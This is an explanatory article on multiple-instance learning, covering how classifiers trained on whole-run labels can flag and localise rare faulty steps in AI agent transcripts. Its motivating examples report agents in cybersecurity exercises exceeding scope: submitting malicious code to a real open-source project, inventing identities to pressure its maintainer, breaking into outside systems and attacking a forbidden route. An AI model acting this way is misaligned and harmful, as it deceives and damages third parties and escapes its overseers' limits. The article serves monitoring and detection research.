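# Training classifiers from coarse labels when failures are rare and seldom marked where they occur

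## Coarse labels, fine labels and rare failures

Multiple-instance learning trains models on labels that each cover a whole collection of items, even though the feature that determines the label may be in only one of them. For example, a diagnosis covers a whole tissue slide, though the tumour may occupy a small corner of it, and a user's complaint covers a whole chatbot conversation, though a single reply provoked it. Hospitals and companies collect such labels in their ordinary work, which makes them cheap. A classifier trained on these labels can often learn to flag new slides or conversations, but it can't necessarily find the tumour or the reply.

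The same difficulty arises in runs of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, running commands and using software tools. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the exercise, all in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it.

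This can be recorded with one label per run (10 bad, 112 not) or one label for each of the 19 actions. With only the run-level labels, a reader knows which transcripts to open but not which steps to read. The reader also can't see how unevenly the actions were distributed. Two were in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 17 were spread across nine runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Labelling each action took more work. AISI staff spent hours and then days on the transcripts, combining automated scans with expert reading. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

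### Bags, instances and the standard assumption

Researchers call a collection that carries one label a bag and each unit in it an instance. An agent's run is a bag, and each step is an instance. In pathology, the bag is a slide and the instances are patches cut from it (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025, *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*). A coarse label applies to the whole bag, while a fine label applies to an instance or a marked region.

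Two numbers describe how rare failures are. Prevalence is the share of bags that are positive, meaning they contain what the classifier is meant to detect. In the AISI exercise it was 10 in 122, about 8%. The witness rate is the share of instances in a positive bag that are positive. A run of 1,000 steps with two faulty ones has a witness rate of 0.2%, regardless of how common faulty runs are.

Most of the theory uses the standard assumption that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), which presents a method for teaching agents to avoid risky behaviour, defines the bag label Y for K instances with hidden labels y₁, …, y_K, each 0 or 1. Y is 0 if every y_k is 0 and 1 otherwise, so it equals the largest of the y_k.

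The two coarse labels therefore differ greatly in how much they reveal about individual steps. A correct negative label on a run of 1,000 steps means that none of them contains a fault, so it is as good as 1,000 fine labels. A positive label on the same run guarantees only that at least one step contains a fault, without showing which.

The assumption also links how rare failures are per step to how rare they are per run. If each step independently had probability q of being faulty, a run of K steps would be positive with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. With q at 1 in 100,000 and K at 1,000, about 1 run in 100 would be positive, so failures can be much more common per run than per step. Real faults cluster, as they did in the AISI runs, so the same number of faulty steps falls in fewer runs than it would if faults were independent.

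Multiple-instance learning began with drug research. In "Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles" (1997), Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez set out to predict whether a molecule would be active. A molecule can bend into many shapes, and it is active if at least one of them fits a binding site on a larger molecule. The laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape binds. So the molecule is a bag and each shape is an instance. The rectangles are boxes in the space of shape measurements, and the learner looks for a box that holds at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive one. Chemists still work this way. Zankov, Polishchuk and colleagues (2025) treat molecules as bags of shapes in one test of *milearn*, their software package for multiple-instance learning.

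Whether the standard assumption holds depends on what counts as an instance. Zankov and colleagues built an artificial task in which two proteins interact only if each contains a particular short sequence. No stretch of either protein is enough by itself, so they made each instance a pair of stretches, one from each protein. With that choice, a positive bag does contain a positive instance. The same problem arises with agent runs. Reading a password file may be part of the job, and so may uploading a file to an outside server, but uploading the password file is a breach. If each step is judged alone, the run is positive but none of its instances are. Other bag labels depend on all the instances rather than on a single positive one, as in another of the *milearn* tests, where the label is the average of five handwritten digits.

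### Inexact, inaccurate and incomplete labels

A coarse label is correct but given at the wrong resolution. Zabihollahy and colleagues call this inexact supervision and distinguish it from two other defects. Supervision is inaccurate when some labels are wrong, for instance because an inexperienced pathologist misread a slide. It is incomplete when many examples have no label, for example when a hospital has thousands of slides and experts have had time to annotate only a few.

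In practice, an inexact label easily becomes an inaccurate one. Burnwal and colleagues start from whole runs that someone has marked as unsafe, because this is easier than assigning a safety cost to every moment of a run. To save computation, they then cut the runs into segments. Each segment inherits the mark of its run, but the mark may be false because a segment of an unsafe run can be safe. Label copying does this deliberately and at scale by giving every instance the label of its bag.

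Missing labels cause a similar problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in them in August. Anyone who had trained a classifier in the meantime by labelling every unreported transcript as clean would have trained it to treat a break-in as acceptable.

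A label can also be right for one question and wrong for another, so researchers need to define "positive" before they count cases. Some prompts in the AISI exercise mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such prompts. These are not the 10 runs that included unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

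### Flagging, ranking and finding the first fault

A classifier trained on coarse labels may have to flag bags, rank the instances inside a bag by how suspicious they are, or point to the first faulty instance. Each of these jobs has its own measures, and a good score on one job is weak evidence of how well the classifier does the others.

The usual measure for flagging is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive bag scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The AISI exercise has 10 positive and 112 negative runs, so its AUROC is the share of 1,120 pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Precision and recall (also called sensitivity) depend on the threshold chosen for flagging. Precision is the share of flagged items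 that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags.

The same measures can evaluate how well a model ranks instances instead of bags, provided that fine labels are available to check against. Two kinds of model produce instance-level scores for language models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text), and it can score every token (a word or piece of a word). A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, whereas an outcome-based scorer evaluates only the final answer.

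When the fine label is a region, researchers usually measure overlap, which is the area that both the model and the expert marked divided by the area that either marked. Overlap doesn't show whether the model marked too little or too much. Suppose the expert marks 100 patches. A model that marks only 50 of those misses half the tumour and has an overlap of 0.5. A model that marks all 100 along with 100 healthy patches has the same overlap, but it wastes half the time a pathologist spends checking its marks.

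Finding the first fault only makes sense when instances come in order, as the steps of an agent's run or a mathematical proof do. The classical theory treats a bag as an unordered set, so no fault in it comes first. In ordered data, the first fault matters because later ones may simply follow from it. First-error F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty runs in which the model picks exactly the first faulty step, and the share of clean runs that it passes as clean. The harmonic mean stays low if either accuracy is low. A model that passes 95% of clean runs and finds the first fault in 20% of faulty ones scores 0.33, while the plain average would be 0.58.

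A hypothetical eight-step run shows how far these measures can diverge. At step 3 the agent opens an anonymous connection, which the rules of this exercise allow. At step 5 it creates a fake account, and at step 6 it uses that account to submit malicious code.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model's score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

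If we score a run by its highest step score, this run gets 0.97. Taking the maximum is one example of a pooling function, a rule that turns instance scores into a bag score. If every faulty run contains such a connection and no clean run does, the model separates the two groups perfectly and its AUROC on runs is 1. Within this run it does much worse, giving its highest score to a clean step. It correctly orders 9 of the 12 pairs of one faulty and one clean step, an AUROC of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5 it marks steps 3 and 6, so precision and recall are both one half and the overlap is one third. The first step it marks is step 3, but the first fault is at step 5, so the run counts as a miss on the first-error measure.

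The run-level labels would not have corrected this, because the connection predicted them perfectly. The alarm in the real AISI case worked similarly. Security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, but people had to read the agent's activity to find the malicious code proposal.

Results can be good at both levels. Zankov and colleagues made bags of five handwritten digits and labelled a bag positive if it contained a 3. Their model labelled 96% of bags correctly and identified the key digit with 99% accuracy. But half of those bags were positive, and at least one in five digits in a positive bag was a 3, so the task was easier than one where only two steps in a thousand are bad.

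The result of their protein test also depends heavily on how success is defined. The accuracy for finding key instances was 1.0, but finding at least one per bag was enough. In the paper's example, the bag holds two positive instances. The model gave one a weight of 0.9966 and the other 0.0012, barely above the 0.0008 of a negative instance. The ranking is correct, but someone who applied any ordinary threshold would find only one of the two positive instances.

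### What rarity does to a flag

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is faulty and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one clean run in a thousand. Out of a million runs, 100 are faulty and the classifier flags 90 of them. The other 999,900 are clean and it flags about 1,000 of those. A person who opens the roughly 1,090 flagged runs will find a fault in 90, or about 8%. In general, with prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

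precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

At the 8% prevalence of the AISI exercise, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 99%, so the classifier itself is not bad. AUROC would be identical in both settings because it compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. A high AUROC on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to the workload in deployment. Catching all 100 faulty runs would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%.

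A prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is plausible. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents comprising six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A later search of some 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a Claude model for review. Because that stage wasn't meant to detect misconduct, those transcripts were not false alarms in the sense used above, but there were still about 1.3 million of them for every faulty run.

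Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a flag on a transcript that long doesn't mark the step where the failure occurred, the checker still has to do most of the work of finding it, and in the worked example eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. If reading a flagged run takes half an hour and checking one marked step takes two minutes, the 1,090 flags would take 545 hours to check without localisation and 36 hours with it.

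The saving depends on the classifier marking the right step. If it marks a faulty step in only 60% of the faulty runs it flags, a checker who looks only at the marked step will confirm 54 of the 90 and dismiss the other 36 as false alarms. The combined sensitivity of classifier and checker drops from 90% to 54%, but the classifier's AUROC on runs does not change.

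## Mathematical results on when coarse labels reveal the faulty part

Most methods for learning from coarse labels share one training procedure. A model, usually a neural network, gives each of the K instances in a bag a score p_k between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the instance is positive. A pooling function combines these into a bag score P. The training algorithm compares P with the bag label Y and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

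L = −[Y log P + (1 − Y) log(1 − P)].

The loss is −log P for a positive bag and −log(1 − P) for a negative one, where P is the model's probability that the bag is positive. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) derives this loss by treating the bag label as a Bernoulli variable with parameter P.

The loss L does not use instance labels, and an instance's score p_k affects L only through the pooled score P. The gradient for an instance, meaning the size and direction of the correction to its score, is therefore the slope of L with respect to P multiplied by the slope of P with respect to p_k. The slope of L with respect to P is the same for every instance in the bag, so only the pooling function determines how the correction is divided among them.

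### Pooling a single fault among a thousand steps

Mean pooling sets P to the average of the scores, and max pooling sets it to the highest score. Softmax-weighted pooling lies between them:

P = Σ w_k p_k, with w_k = exp(p_k/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

High scores get more weight, and the temperature α controls how much more. As α approaches 0, P approaches the highest score, and as α grows, P approaches the average. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this function to train process reward models from labels that mark only whether the final answer is right.

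In a run of 1,000 steps with one faulty step, a model that scores every step correctly gives the faulty step 1 and the other 999 steps 0. For this case, the table shows the bag score and its slope, which is how fast the bag score changes as one step's score changes.

| Pooling function | Bag score | Slope for the faulty step | Slope for each clean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
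| Softmax-weighted, α = 1 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Softmax-weighted, α = 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.37 | −0.0004 |
| Max | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under mean pooling, the loss on this run is −log 0.001, or about 6.9, even though every step's score is right. Training can reduce this loss only by raising the scores of clean steps, but that increases the loss on clean runs. If half the training runs are faulty and clean steps all look alike to the model, the average loss over all runs is lowest when every clean step scores about 0.5. The bag scores then barely differ, at 0.5000 for a faulty run and 0.4995 for a clean one.

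Averaging instance scores can also give the right bag label when the instance predictions are wrong. *Learning from Majority Label* (Shiku, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) studies bags whose label is the most common class among their instances. In one example, a bag of two instances is labelled class 2, and the model's scores for the three classes are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for one instance and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) for the other. The average scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the model correctly predicts class 2 for the bag, although it predicts class 1 for the first instance and class 3 for the second.

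At a temperature of 1, softmax-weighted pooling is hardly better than the mean, because 999 small weights together still outweigh one larger weight. At 0.1, the faulty step dominates and the slope for clean steps is negative, so training on this run would push their scores further down. In general, the slope for instance k is (w_k/α)(α + p_k − P), where α is the temperature, w_k is the instance's weight, p_k is its score and P is the bag score. The slope is negative for any instance whose score is more than α below the bag score.

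This formula helps when the highest score belongs to the faulty step. Early in training, the highest score may belong to a clean step, and the formula then raises the wrong score and can lower the right one. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the weights as constants when they compute the correction. This makes each slope equal to w_k, which is never negative, and leaves the value of the loss unchanged. Max pooling has a harsher version of the problem because only the top-scoring instance in a positive bag receives any correction, whether or not it is the faulty one.

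Attention pooling, which Ilse and colleagues proposed, combines descriptions of the instances instead of their scores. The network turns each instance into a list of numbers h_k, called an embedding, and a small additional network assigns it a weight:

a_k = exp(wᵀ tanh(V h_k)) / Σ_j exp(wᵀ tanh(V h_j)).

Training sets the vector w and the matrix V. The weighted average z = Σ a_k h_k describes the whole bag, and a final classifier computes P from z. Each embedding h_k receives a correction proportional to its weight a_k, so the bag provides almost no training signal for an instance with almost no attention.

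For one step in 1,000 to receive half the weight, its exponent must exceed the others by log 999, about 6.9. The attention network can learn a gap of any size. In softmax-weighted pooling, scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1/α, and the faulty step can receive half the weight only if the temperature α is below about 0.145. A temperature that suits a ten-step proof may therefore fail on a long agent run.

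### False alarms in long clean bags

Max pooling matches the standard assumption exactly, but it makes the prediction for a clean bag depend on its worst-scored instance. Suppose the model has a specificity of 99.9% per step, so it wrongly marks one clean step in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a clean run of 1,000 steps has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is about 10% for a clean run of 100 steps and practically 100% for one of 10,000 steps.

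When 1 run in 10,000 was faulty, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run already gave a checker eleven false alarms for every real fault. To reach even that rate on 1,000-step runs, the model can wrongly mark only about one clean step in a million. The requirement would be less strict if errors clustered in a few unusual runs, because many errors in the same run count as one false alarm.

Other ways of pooling scores don't avoid this. Softmax-weighted pooling at a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.96 both to a faulty run whose fault scores 1 and to a clean run in which one harmless step scores 1. The two lists of scores are identical, so any function of the scores must give both runs the same result. Noisy-or pooling, P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_K), is sensitive even to very small scores. If every step of a clean 1,000-step run scores 0.001, the bag score is 0.63.

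Mean pooling limits the effect of a single false alarm, but it limits the effect of a single fault in the same way. Ilse and colleagues call it a bad choice for combining instance scores but accept that it can work on embeddings, where a classifier can still process the average. If the embedding is 1 for a faulty step and 0 for a clean one, the average is 0.001 over the example run and 0 over a clean run, so a classifier with a threshold between those values separates the two runs perfectly.

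### Cases in which bag labels cannot identify the fault

In the eight-step run described earlier, an agent opens an anonymous connection, which the rules allow, and later submits malicious code. Suppose that every faulty run contains both actions and no clean run contains either. One rule marks only the connection as faulty, another marks only the submission, and a third marks both. For any given run, all three rules produce the same label, so the run-level labels can't distinguish between them. More runs of the same kind or a larger network wouldn't help. A network will usually learn one of the rules, but which one depends on its architecture and starting point rather than on the data.

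One clean run with an anonymous connection would settle the question, because a correct negative label means that no step in the run is faulty. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives a more extreme example. If every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, every bag is positive and the labels carry no information about which instance is which.

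In other cases the labels and data would be enough to locate the faulty part, but the training objective doesn't reward locating it. Jia and colleagues study mathematical solutions, where an error at one step undermines everything after it. They treat each prefix of a solution (step 1, steps 1 and 2, and so on) as an instance and count it as positive if it contains an error. If the first error is at step 5 of 8, the last four prefixes are positive. The final prefix is the complete solution, so it always has the same label as the bag.

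A model can therefore achieve a perfect loss under max pooling by scoring the complete solution correctly and giving 0 to every shorter prefix. Such a model would place every error at the last step. A model that marks all four positive prefixes achieves the same loss, so max pooling does not favor it. Jia and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained with max pooling, and they expect attention pooling to be prone to it too, because all the attention can go to the last prefix.

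Softmax-weighted pooling does give a higher bag score to the model that scores the prefixes correctly. At a temperature of 1, the model that marks all four positive prefixes gets 0.73, while the model that marks only the last gets 0.28. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores are 0.99995 and 0.9997, a difference so small that ordinary training noise could hide it.

### Independent instances and one-sided noise

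In 1998 Avrim Blum and Adam Kalai proved that coarse labels are enough under a strong assumption. As Sabato and Tishby state the theorem, all instances, including those in the same bag, must come independently from a single distribution. Then, if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of rules from individually labelled instances with one-sided random noise, an efficient algorithm can also learn it from bags. The computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the bags and the number of examples.

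The idea is to draw one instance at random from each bag and give it the label of the bag. A truly positive instance always gets a positive label, because its presence makes the bag positive. A truly negative instance sometimes gets a positive label too, when one of the other instances in its bag is positive. Under independence, the chance of that is the same for every negative instance whatever it contains:

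η = 1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1),

which is the earlier formula for the share of positive runs, applied to the other K − 1 instances. With the same figures as before (1 faulty step in 100,000 and 1,000 steps per run), η is again about 1%. So a harmless kind of step carries a positive label about 1% of the time, while a faulty kind carries one every time. A learner with enough data can tell them apart, even though only about one in 1,000 of the steps with a positive label is really faulty. This is the theoretical case for label copying, and for the noise corrections that researchers have built on it.

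Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the steps are not independent, and η differs from one kind of step to another. In the example, η is 100% for the anonymous connection, the same as for a real fault, so the difference the theorem relies on disappears. Image patches from one slide are not independent either, because they resemble their neighbours. Sabato and Tishby consider the independence assumption irrelevant to many applications, and most practical methods don't make it.

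Learning can be computationally hard when bags come from an arbitrary distribution, in which instances may depend on each other in any way. Auer, Long and Srinivasan showed this in 1998 for axis-parallel rectangles, the boxes that Dietterich and colleagues had used to predict drug activity. An algorithm that learned a suitable box in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of measurements could also learn formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of alternative conditions, each requiring several features at once. Sabato and Tishby note that this is possible only if RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. RP = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm.

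This obstacle concerns computing time, because even if the bags contain enough information to determine a good box, finding it could take impossibly long in the worst case. The result covers only one class of rules, and it doesn't show that other classes are hard or that typical data are as hard as the worst case.

### How many bags a learner needs

Sabato and Tishby studied how much more data a learner needs as bags grow larger. Their answer holds for any class of instance rules and any known rule that turns instance labels into a bag label, even when instances depend on one another. It uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A learner needs more examples to rule out the wrong rules in a more flexible class.

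If the instance rules have VC dimension d and no bag has more than r instances, the corresponding bag rules have a VC dimension of at most

max{16, 2d log₂(2er)},

where e is about 2.718. With bags of 10 the bound is about 11.5d, with bags of 1,000 it is about 25d, and with bags of a million about 45d. Making the bags a hundred times larger, from 10 to 1,000, only slightly more than doubles it.

The proof uses the fact that if two bag rules label a bag differently, the instance rules behind them must label at least one of its instances differently. So the number of ways to label m bags can't exceed the number of ways to label the rm instances inside them, which a classical lemma limits to (erm/d)^d for instance rules of VC dimension d. Labelling the bags in every possible way would take 2^m labellings, which exceeds this limit once m reaches roughly d log r. Sabato and Tishby also prove lower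 bounds showing that the logarithmic growth is unavoidable in general. For linear classifiers with n features, the VC dimension on bags is at least ⌊n/3⌋⌊log₂ 2r⌋.

Sabato and Tishby also describe an algorithm that learns bag labels using any instance learner that can handle one-sided errors. Its running time is polynomial in the bag size. This does not contradict the hardness result for rectangles, because the algorithm is efficient only if the instance learner is. For rectangles with many measurements, an efficient instance learner of this kind would give a way to learn formulas in disjunctive normal form efficiently, which nobody knew how to do for general distributions when they wrote.

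For rare failures, the bound's measure of error and its dependence on model flexibility matter more than the mild effect of bag size. The error is the share of bags a classifier gets wrong, so at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of only 0.01%. Guaranteeing that a classifier catches nine faulty runs in ten requires an error below 1 in 100,000, and the number of bags needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the permitted error. A linear classifier with 99 features and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 100, which gives a bound of about 2,500 for bags of 1,000. Möllers, Sextro and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* that real collections often contain only a few dozen labelled bags, and warn that flexible methods such as attention pooling may overfit at that size.

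The guarantee also doesn't extend to single instances. Sabato and Tishby say they do not try to classify them, and they use their example of bags with one positive and one negative instance to explain why this is impossible in general. A learner can therefore meet the guarantee and still point to the wrong step in every faulty run.

### Which pooling designs can learn instance labels

Jang and Kwon (2024) address this gap in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* They use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a method succeeds if, given enough examples, it very probably achieves an error below any level chosen in advance. They define this separately for bags and for instances, and find significant gaps between current deep-learning methods and what instance-level learning requires. Jia and colleagues cite the paper as showing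 that attention pooling, the most widely used design, is not PAC-learnable.

Attention can fail to locate faults even when the classifier predicts the bag labels correctly. Suppose the embedding is again 1 for a faulty step and 0 for a clean one, and the attention network gives the faulty step half the average weight, 0.0005 in a run of 1,000 steps. The pooled value is then 0.0005 for the faulty run and 0 for a clean run. A final classifier can separate these perfectly, so the bag labels don't rule out this solution, even though the faulty step has the lowest attention weight in its run.

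Attention weights also sum to 1 in every bag, so even in a clean run some step has the highest weight. A reader who treats that weight as a probability of fault would be misled. Ilse and colleagues expect positive instances to have high weights in the ideal case, and they describe the weights as a proxy for instance scores. They also note earlier findings that methods which did produce instance scores had low accuracy on instances, and that different methods disagreed about which instances were positive.

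Some later designs keep an explicit score for each instance. Conjunctive pooling, for example, computes attention weights and instance scores separately and then multiplies them, so the classifier scores each step without access to its attention weight. This removes one way for the attention network to take over classification. Like every pooling function, though, it can't separate two actions that always occur together.

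### A consistency theorem for softmax-weighted pooling

In 2026 Jia and colleagues proved that softmax-weighted pooling can recover instance labels under stated conditions. The bags must satisfy the standard assumption, with correct labels and at most N instances each. The instances in a bag may depend on each other in any way. The remaining condition, called the M-assumption, concerns negative instances. For any set S of negative instances that occurs with positive probability, there must be a fixed number M such that

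Pr(a bag is positive and contains a member of S) / Pr(a bag is negative and contains a member of S) ≤ M.

The same M must work for every such set, so no kind of harmless instance may occur almost exclusively in faulty bags. Among the bags that contain a member of S, the share of positive ones can be at most M/(1 + M). Blum and Kalai's theorem required every harmless instance to have the same chance η of a positive label, whatever its content. Here that chance may vary between kinds of instance, as long as it stays a fixed distance below 1.

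Under these conditions, there is a temperature low enough that the expected loss has a single minimum, where the model scores 1 on every positive instance and 0 on every negative one, except for instances that occur with probability zero. A companion theorem shows that the objective is statistically consistent, meaning that as the expected loss approaches its lowest value, the probability that a random bag contains a badly scored instance approaches zero.

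Raising the score of a positive instance to 1 always raises the bag score, which lowers the loss on positive bags. It doesn't change the loss on negative bags, because they contain no positive instances. So every positive instance scores 1 when the loss is at its minimum.

If the model also gives a high score to a harmless kind of step, the loss on faulty runs can fall, but only slightly, because the true fault has already brought the bag score close to 1. The loss on clean runs rises sharply, because a bag score that should be 0 is now close to 1. As the temperature falls, the possible reduction in loss per faulty run shrinks towards zero, while the increase per clean run grows without limit.

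For bags of up to 1,000 instances and a temperature of 0.01, the inequalities in the proof imply a gain of at most 0.045 per faulty run and a penalty of at least 2.3 per clean run. One clean run with the harmless step therefore outweighs about 51 faulty ones. The proof needs the M-assumption here because if the step occurs in 1,000 faulty runs for every clean one, the small gains add up to more than the penalty. If the step never occurs in a clean run, there is no penalty, and the loss is lowest when the model marks the harmless step along with the real fault. In the example of the connection and the code submission, softmax-weighted pooling would mark both.

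The proof gives an explicit temperature range that depends on N and M. For bags of up to 1,000 instances, the range is as follows.

| M | Temperature must be below about |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

These limits are sufficient for the proof, but higher temperatures may also work. One part of the proof requires a temperature below 0.5 for bags of any size, so it does not cover the temperature of 1 that Jia and colleagues used in their main experiments. They acknowledge that a low temperature protects against marking harmless steps but also concentrates the correction on one instance, so the classifier learns little from other positive instances, as the faint preference in the eight-step example showed.

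### When rare-failure data violate the condition

The M-assumption can hold even when faults are rare. If 1 run in 10,000 is faulty, an ordinary action such as opening a file occurs in far more clean runs than faulty ones, so its ratio is close to zero. The assumption is harder to satisfy when harmless actions accompany faults, such as a permitted connection before a break-in or an apology to the user afterwards. M must be very large if these actions hardly ever occur without a fault, and no finite M is enough if they never do.

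How people assemble training data can make this much worse. Suppose a permitted connection occurs in every faulty run and in 1% of clean runs. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about 100 clean runs contain the connection for every faulty one, so the ratio is 0.01. To balance the training set, a developer might keep all the faulty runs and an equal number of clean ones. The ratio then rises to 100, and the temperature limit in the table falls from 0.09 to 0.006.

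With 100 runs of each kind, the developer would expect one clean run with the connection, and there is a 37% chance of having none. If there are none, the training data contain no evidence that the connection is harmless, even though the full collection had many clean runs with it. Discarding clean runs at random thus removes the evidence that distinguishes faults from the harmless actions that accompany them. A developer who has to discard some clean runs would do better to keep those that share unusual actions with the faulty runs, provided that their negative labels are correct.

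For reasoning steps, a correct beginning of a solution is a negative instance, and it occurs in a negative bag only when the model that wrote it finishes without an error. The M-assumption therefore requires that the model reach an error-free end from every correct beginning with probability at least 1/(1 + M). If the model never solves a problem, the correct opening steps appear only in failed attempts, and the final labels can't show that those steps were correct.

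Even where the condition holds, the theorem describes the minimum of the expected loss over unlimited data. It doesn't show that training will reach this minimum or how many bags would be enough. A finite collection of bags can violate the condition even when the underlying distribution satisfies it. For example, in ten faulty runs of 1,000 steps each, most steps will contain some detail, such as a file name or an address, that occurs in no clean run. A flexible network can learn to recognise the run by that detail. Jia and colleagues also worked with short bags, typically under a few dozen prefixes, and leave open whether the method still works with hundreds or thousands of instances per bag.

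## Copying the coarse label to every part, and correcting the noise

Label copying gives each step the label of its run, "faulty" or "clean", and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps, so it needs no pooling function. If the run labels are correct, the only wrong step labels are on harmless steps in faulty runs. At a witness rate w of 1%, 99 of every 100 "faulty" step labels are wrong.

### The score that a classifier learns

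Suppose the training set has equally many steps from faulty and clean runs, and harmless steps look the same in both. Take one feature of a step, such as a command that creates an account. It occurs in a share a of harmless steps and is r times as common among faulty ones, where r is called the likelihood ratio. Its frequency is then wra + (1 − w)a among steps with the label "faulty" and a among steps with the label "clean". With enough data, a flexible classifier scores the feature by the share of its occurrences that carry the label "faulty":

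score = (wr + 1 − w) / (wr + 2 − w).

The frequency a cancels out. The score rises with r, so the classifier ranks steps correctly even though nearly all of its "faulty" labels are wrong. These are the values at a witness rate of 1%:

| Likelihood ratio r | Learned score | Chance that such a step in a faulty run is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.497 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.522 | 9% |
| 300 | 0.800 | 75% |
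| 1,000 | 0.917 | 91% |

The usual threshold of 0.5 is far too low, because it marks any feature that is slightly more common in faulty steps. The right threshold depends on where the developer uses the classifier. Within a run known to be faulty, a step is more likely faulty than not once r exceeds 99, which corresponds to a score of 0.66. If 1 run in 10,000 is faulty, about one step in a million is faulty, and a step must score about 0.9999 before it is as likely to be faulty as not.

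### When the setting scores higher than the failure

The ranking is correct only if harmless steps look the same in both kinds of run. If agents misbehave mainly in exercises with live internet access, ordinary web requests might be five times as common among the harmless steps of faulty runs as among the steps of clean runs. Even if no web request is a fault, its score would then be 5(1 − w) / (5(1 − w) + 1), or about 0.83 at a witness rate of 1%. That is higher than the 0.80 for a true sign of failure with r = 300.

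The classifier has learned the setting in which failures happen instead of the failures. In general, if a harmless feature is c times as common in the benign part of faulty runs as in clean runs, a true sign outranks it only when

r > (c − 1)(1 − w) / w.

For c = 5, r must exceed 396 at a witness rate of 1% and almost 4,000 at 0.1%. A moderate excess like this would not by itself violate the M-assumption that the consistency theorem for softmax-weighted pooling requires. Label copying is more fragile because it treats every harmless step in a faulty run as a full positive example.

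As with pooling, it helps to train on clean runs that resemble the faulty ones. If the developer takes the clean runs from the same internet exercises and c falls from 5 to 1.2, a true sign needs an r of only about 20. But this works only for differences in setting that the developer has thought of.

The same weakness can affect methods that don't train on copied labels directly. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use labels on whole samples to find internal features of a language model that indicate harmful text. They take each feature's highest activation in each sample, compare the averages for unsafe and safe samples, and typically keep the 32 features with the largest standardised difference. They expect irrelevant background to average out if the collection is large enough. That works for background that is equally common in safe and unsafe samples. But if a harmless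 topic usually accompanies harmful text, features that respond to the topic can also score highly, and adding more samples of the same kind won't correct this.

Fine labels don't rule out shortcuts either. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, and two safeguards trained on token labels tended to intervene before that point. They attribute this to the safeguards overreacting to individual keywords.

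### Ranking without knowing the witness rate

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a general result about ranking with contaminated classes, meaning classes in which a fixed share of the examples belongs to the other class. For label copying, it becomes

AUROC on copied labels = w × (true AUROC) + (1 − w)/2.

Here the true AUROC is the one that correct step labels would give. Because the relation is a straight line with a positive slope, the model with the highest AUROC on copied labels also has the highest true AUROC, so the developer can pick the best model without knowing w. The theorem assumes that the harmless steps mixed into the faulty class are representative of harmless steps in general.

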